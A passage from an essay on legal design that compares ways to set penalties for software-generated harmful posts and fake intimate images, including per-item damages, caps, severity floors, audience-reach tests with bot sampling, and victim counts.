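| More than 2,500 items in a day | Threshold exceeded 40-fold | No offence |
| $500 for each item | $50 million | $500 |
| 5,000 views or 500 reposts | Not serious | Not serious |
| Mental illness in the victim | Serious | Serious |
| Share of the whole loss | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Results under the first two rules depend on the software and would be the same if the colleague had laughed at the posts instead of having a breakdown. The audience threshold does not account for the injury in either case. Only the last two rules depend on what happened to the colleague, and both require evidence that the posts caused the breakdown, which a defence lawyer would dispute.

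There is a case for punishing the first person more, because someone who publishes 100,000 accusations may be trying to reach thousands of people, and the law often punishes failed attempts. But when software wrote the posts, their number is weak evidence of such an attempt. Paying to promote the posts, or running hundreds of established accounts, would be much better evidence.

### Choices for someone drafting a rule

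A drafter who wants to keep a fixed sum per item can cap the total. In class actions under the American law on debt collection, for example, additional damages for the whole class can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less. A cap prevents totals like the one in ViSalus, but once a company has reached it, further violations cost nothing. A rich company may treat the cap as a business expense, and a company facing a cap based on net worth can keep its assets in another firm. Thresholds instead reward people who split their output among several accounts or companies to stay below the line.

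Changing the unit used to calculate a penalty can work better than capping the total. American copyright law sets fixed damages for each work infringed, however many copies someone makes. A law on fake intimate images could likewise set a sum for each person depicted, however many images there are.

A severity floor makes an offence serious whenever a specified injury occurs, with no minimum number of items, viewers or victims. It is the only option here that reliably covers a single devastating image. The injury can be hard to prove, because suicide and mental illness usually have several causes, and a trial may expose the victim's medical history. People seeking compensation can exaggerate, and an offender may choose victims who are too frightened or ashamed to testify. A rule can avoid some of these problems by listing events that a court can check, as the hardship rule in American fraud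 sentencing does. For other injuries, the list could include hospital treatment, a lost job or a change of school, although it would miss victims who suffered badly but experienced none of these events.

A reach test suits public falsehoods if the law counts people rather than views. Courts could use the sampling method from AlienChat to account for bots. Suppose 8,000 accounts viewed a post, and an expert checks a random 400 and finds that 300 belong to real people. The estimate is 6,000 real viewers, with a 95% range of about 5,700 to 6,300, which is above a threshold of 5,000. If 7,000 accounts had viewed the post, with the same sample result, the range would be about 4,950 to 5,550, which includes the threshold, so a criminal court should hesitate to convict on the number alone. The method depends on platforms keeping records and handing them over, and it gets harder as automated accounts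 become more lifelike. A reach test should also never be the only route to a serious penalty, because a blackmail message may be seen by only one person.

A test that counts victims is harder to inflate, since software can't create more real people. It can still miss victims who don't know about an image or whom investigators can't identify, so an offender gains by hiding who the victims are. A court can reduce that gain by counting the distinct people visible in the files, whether or not anyone has identified them. Wholly generated images need a separate offence with its own penalty, because a penalty set per victim would be zero.
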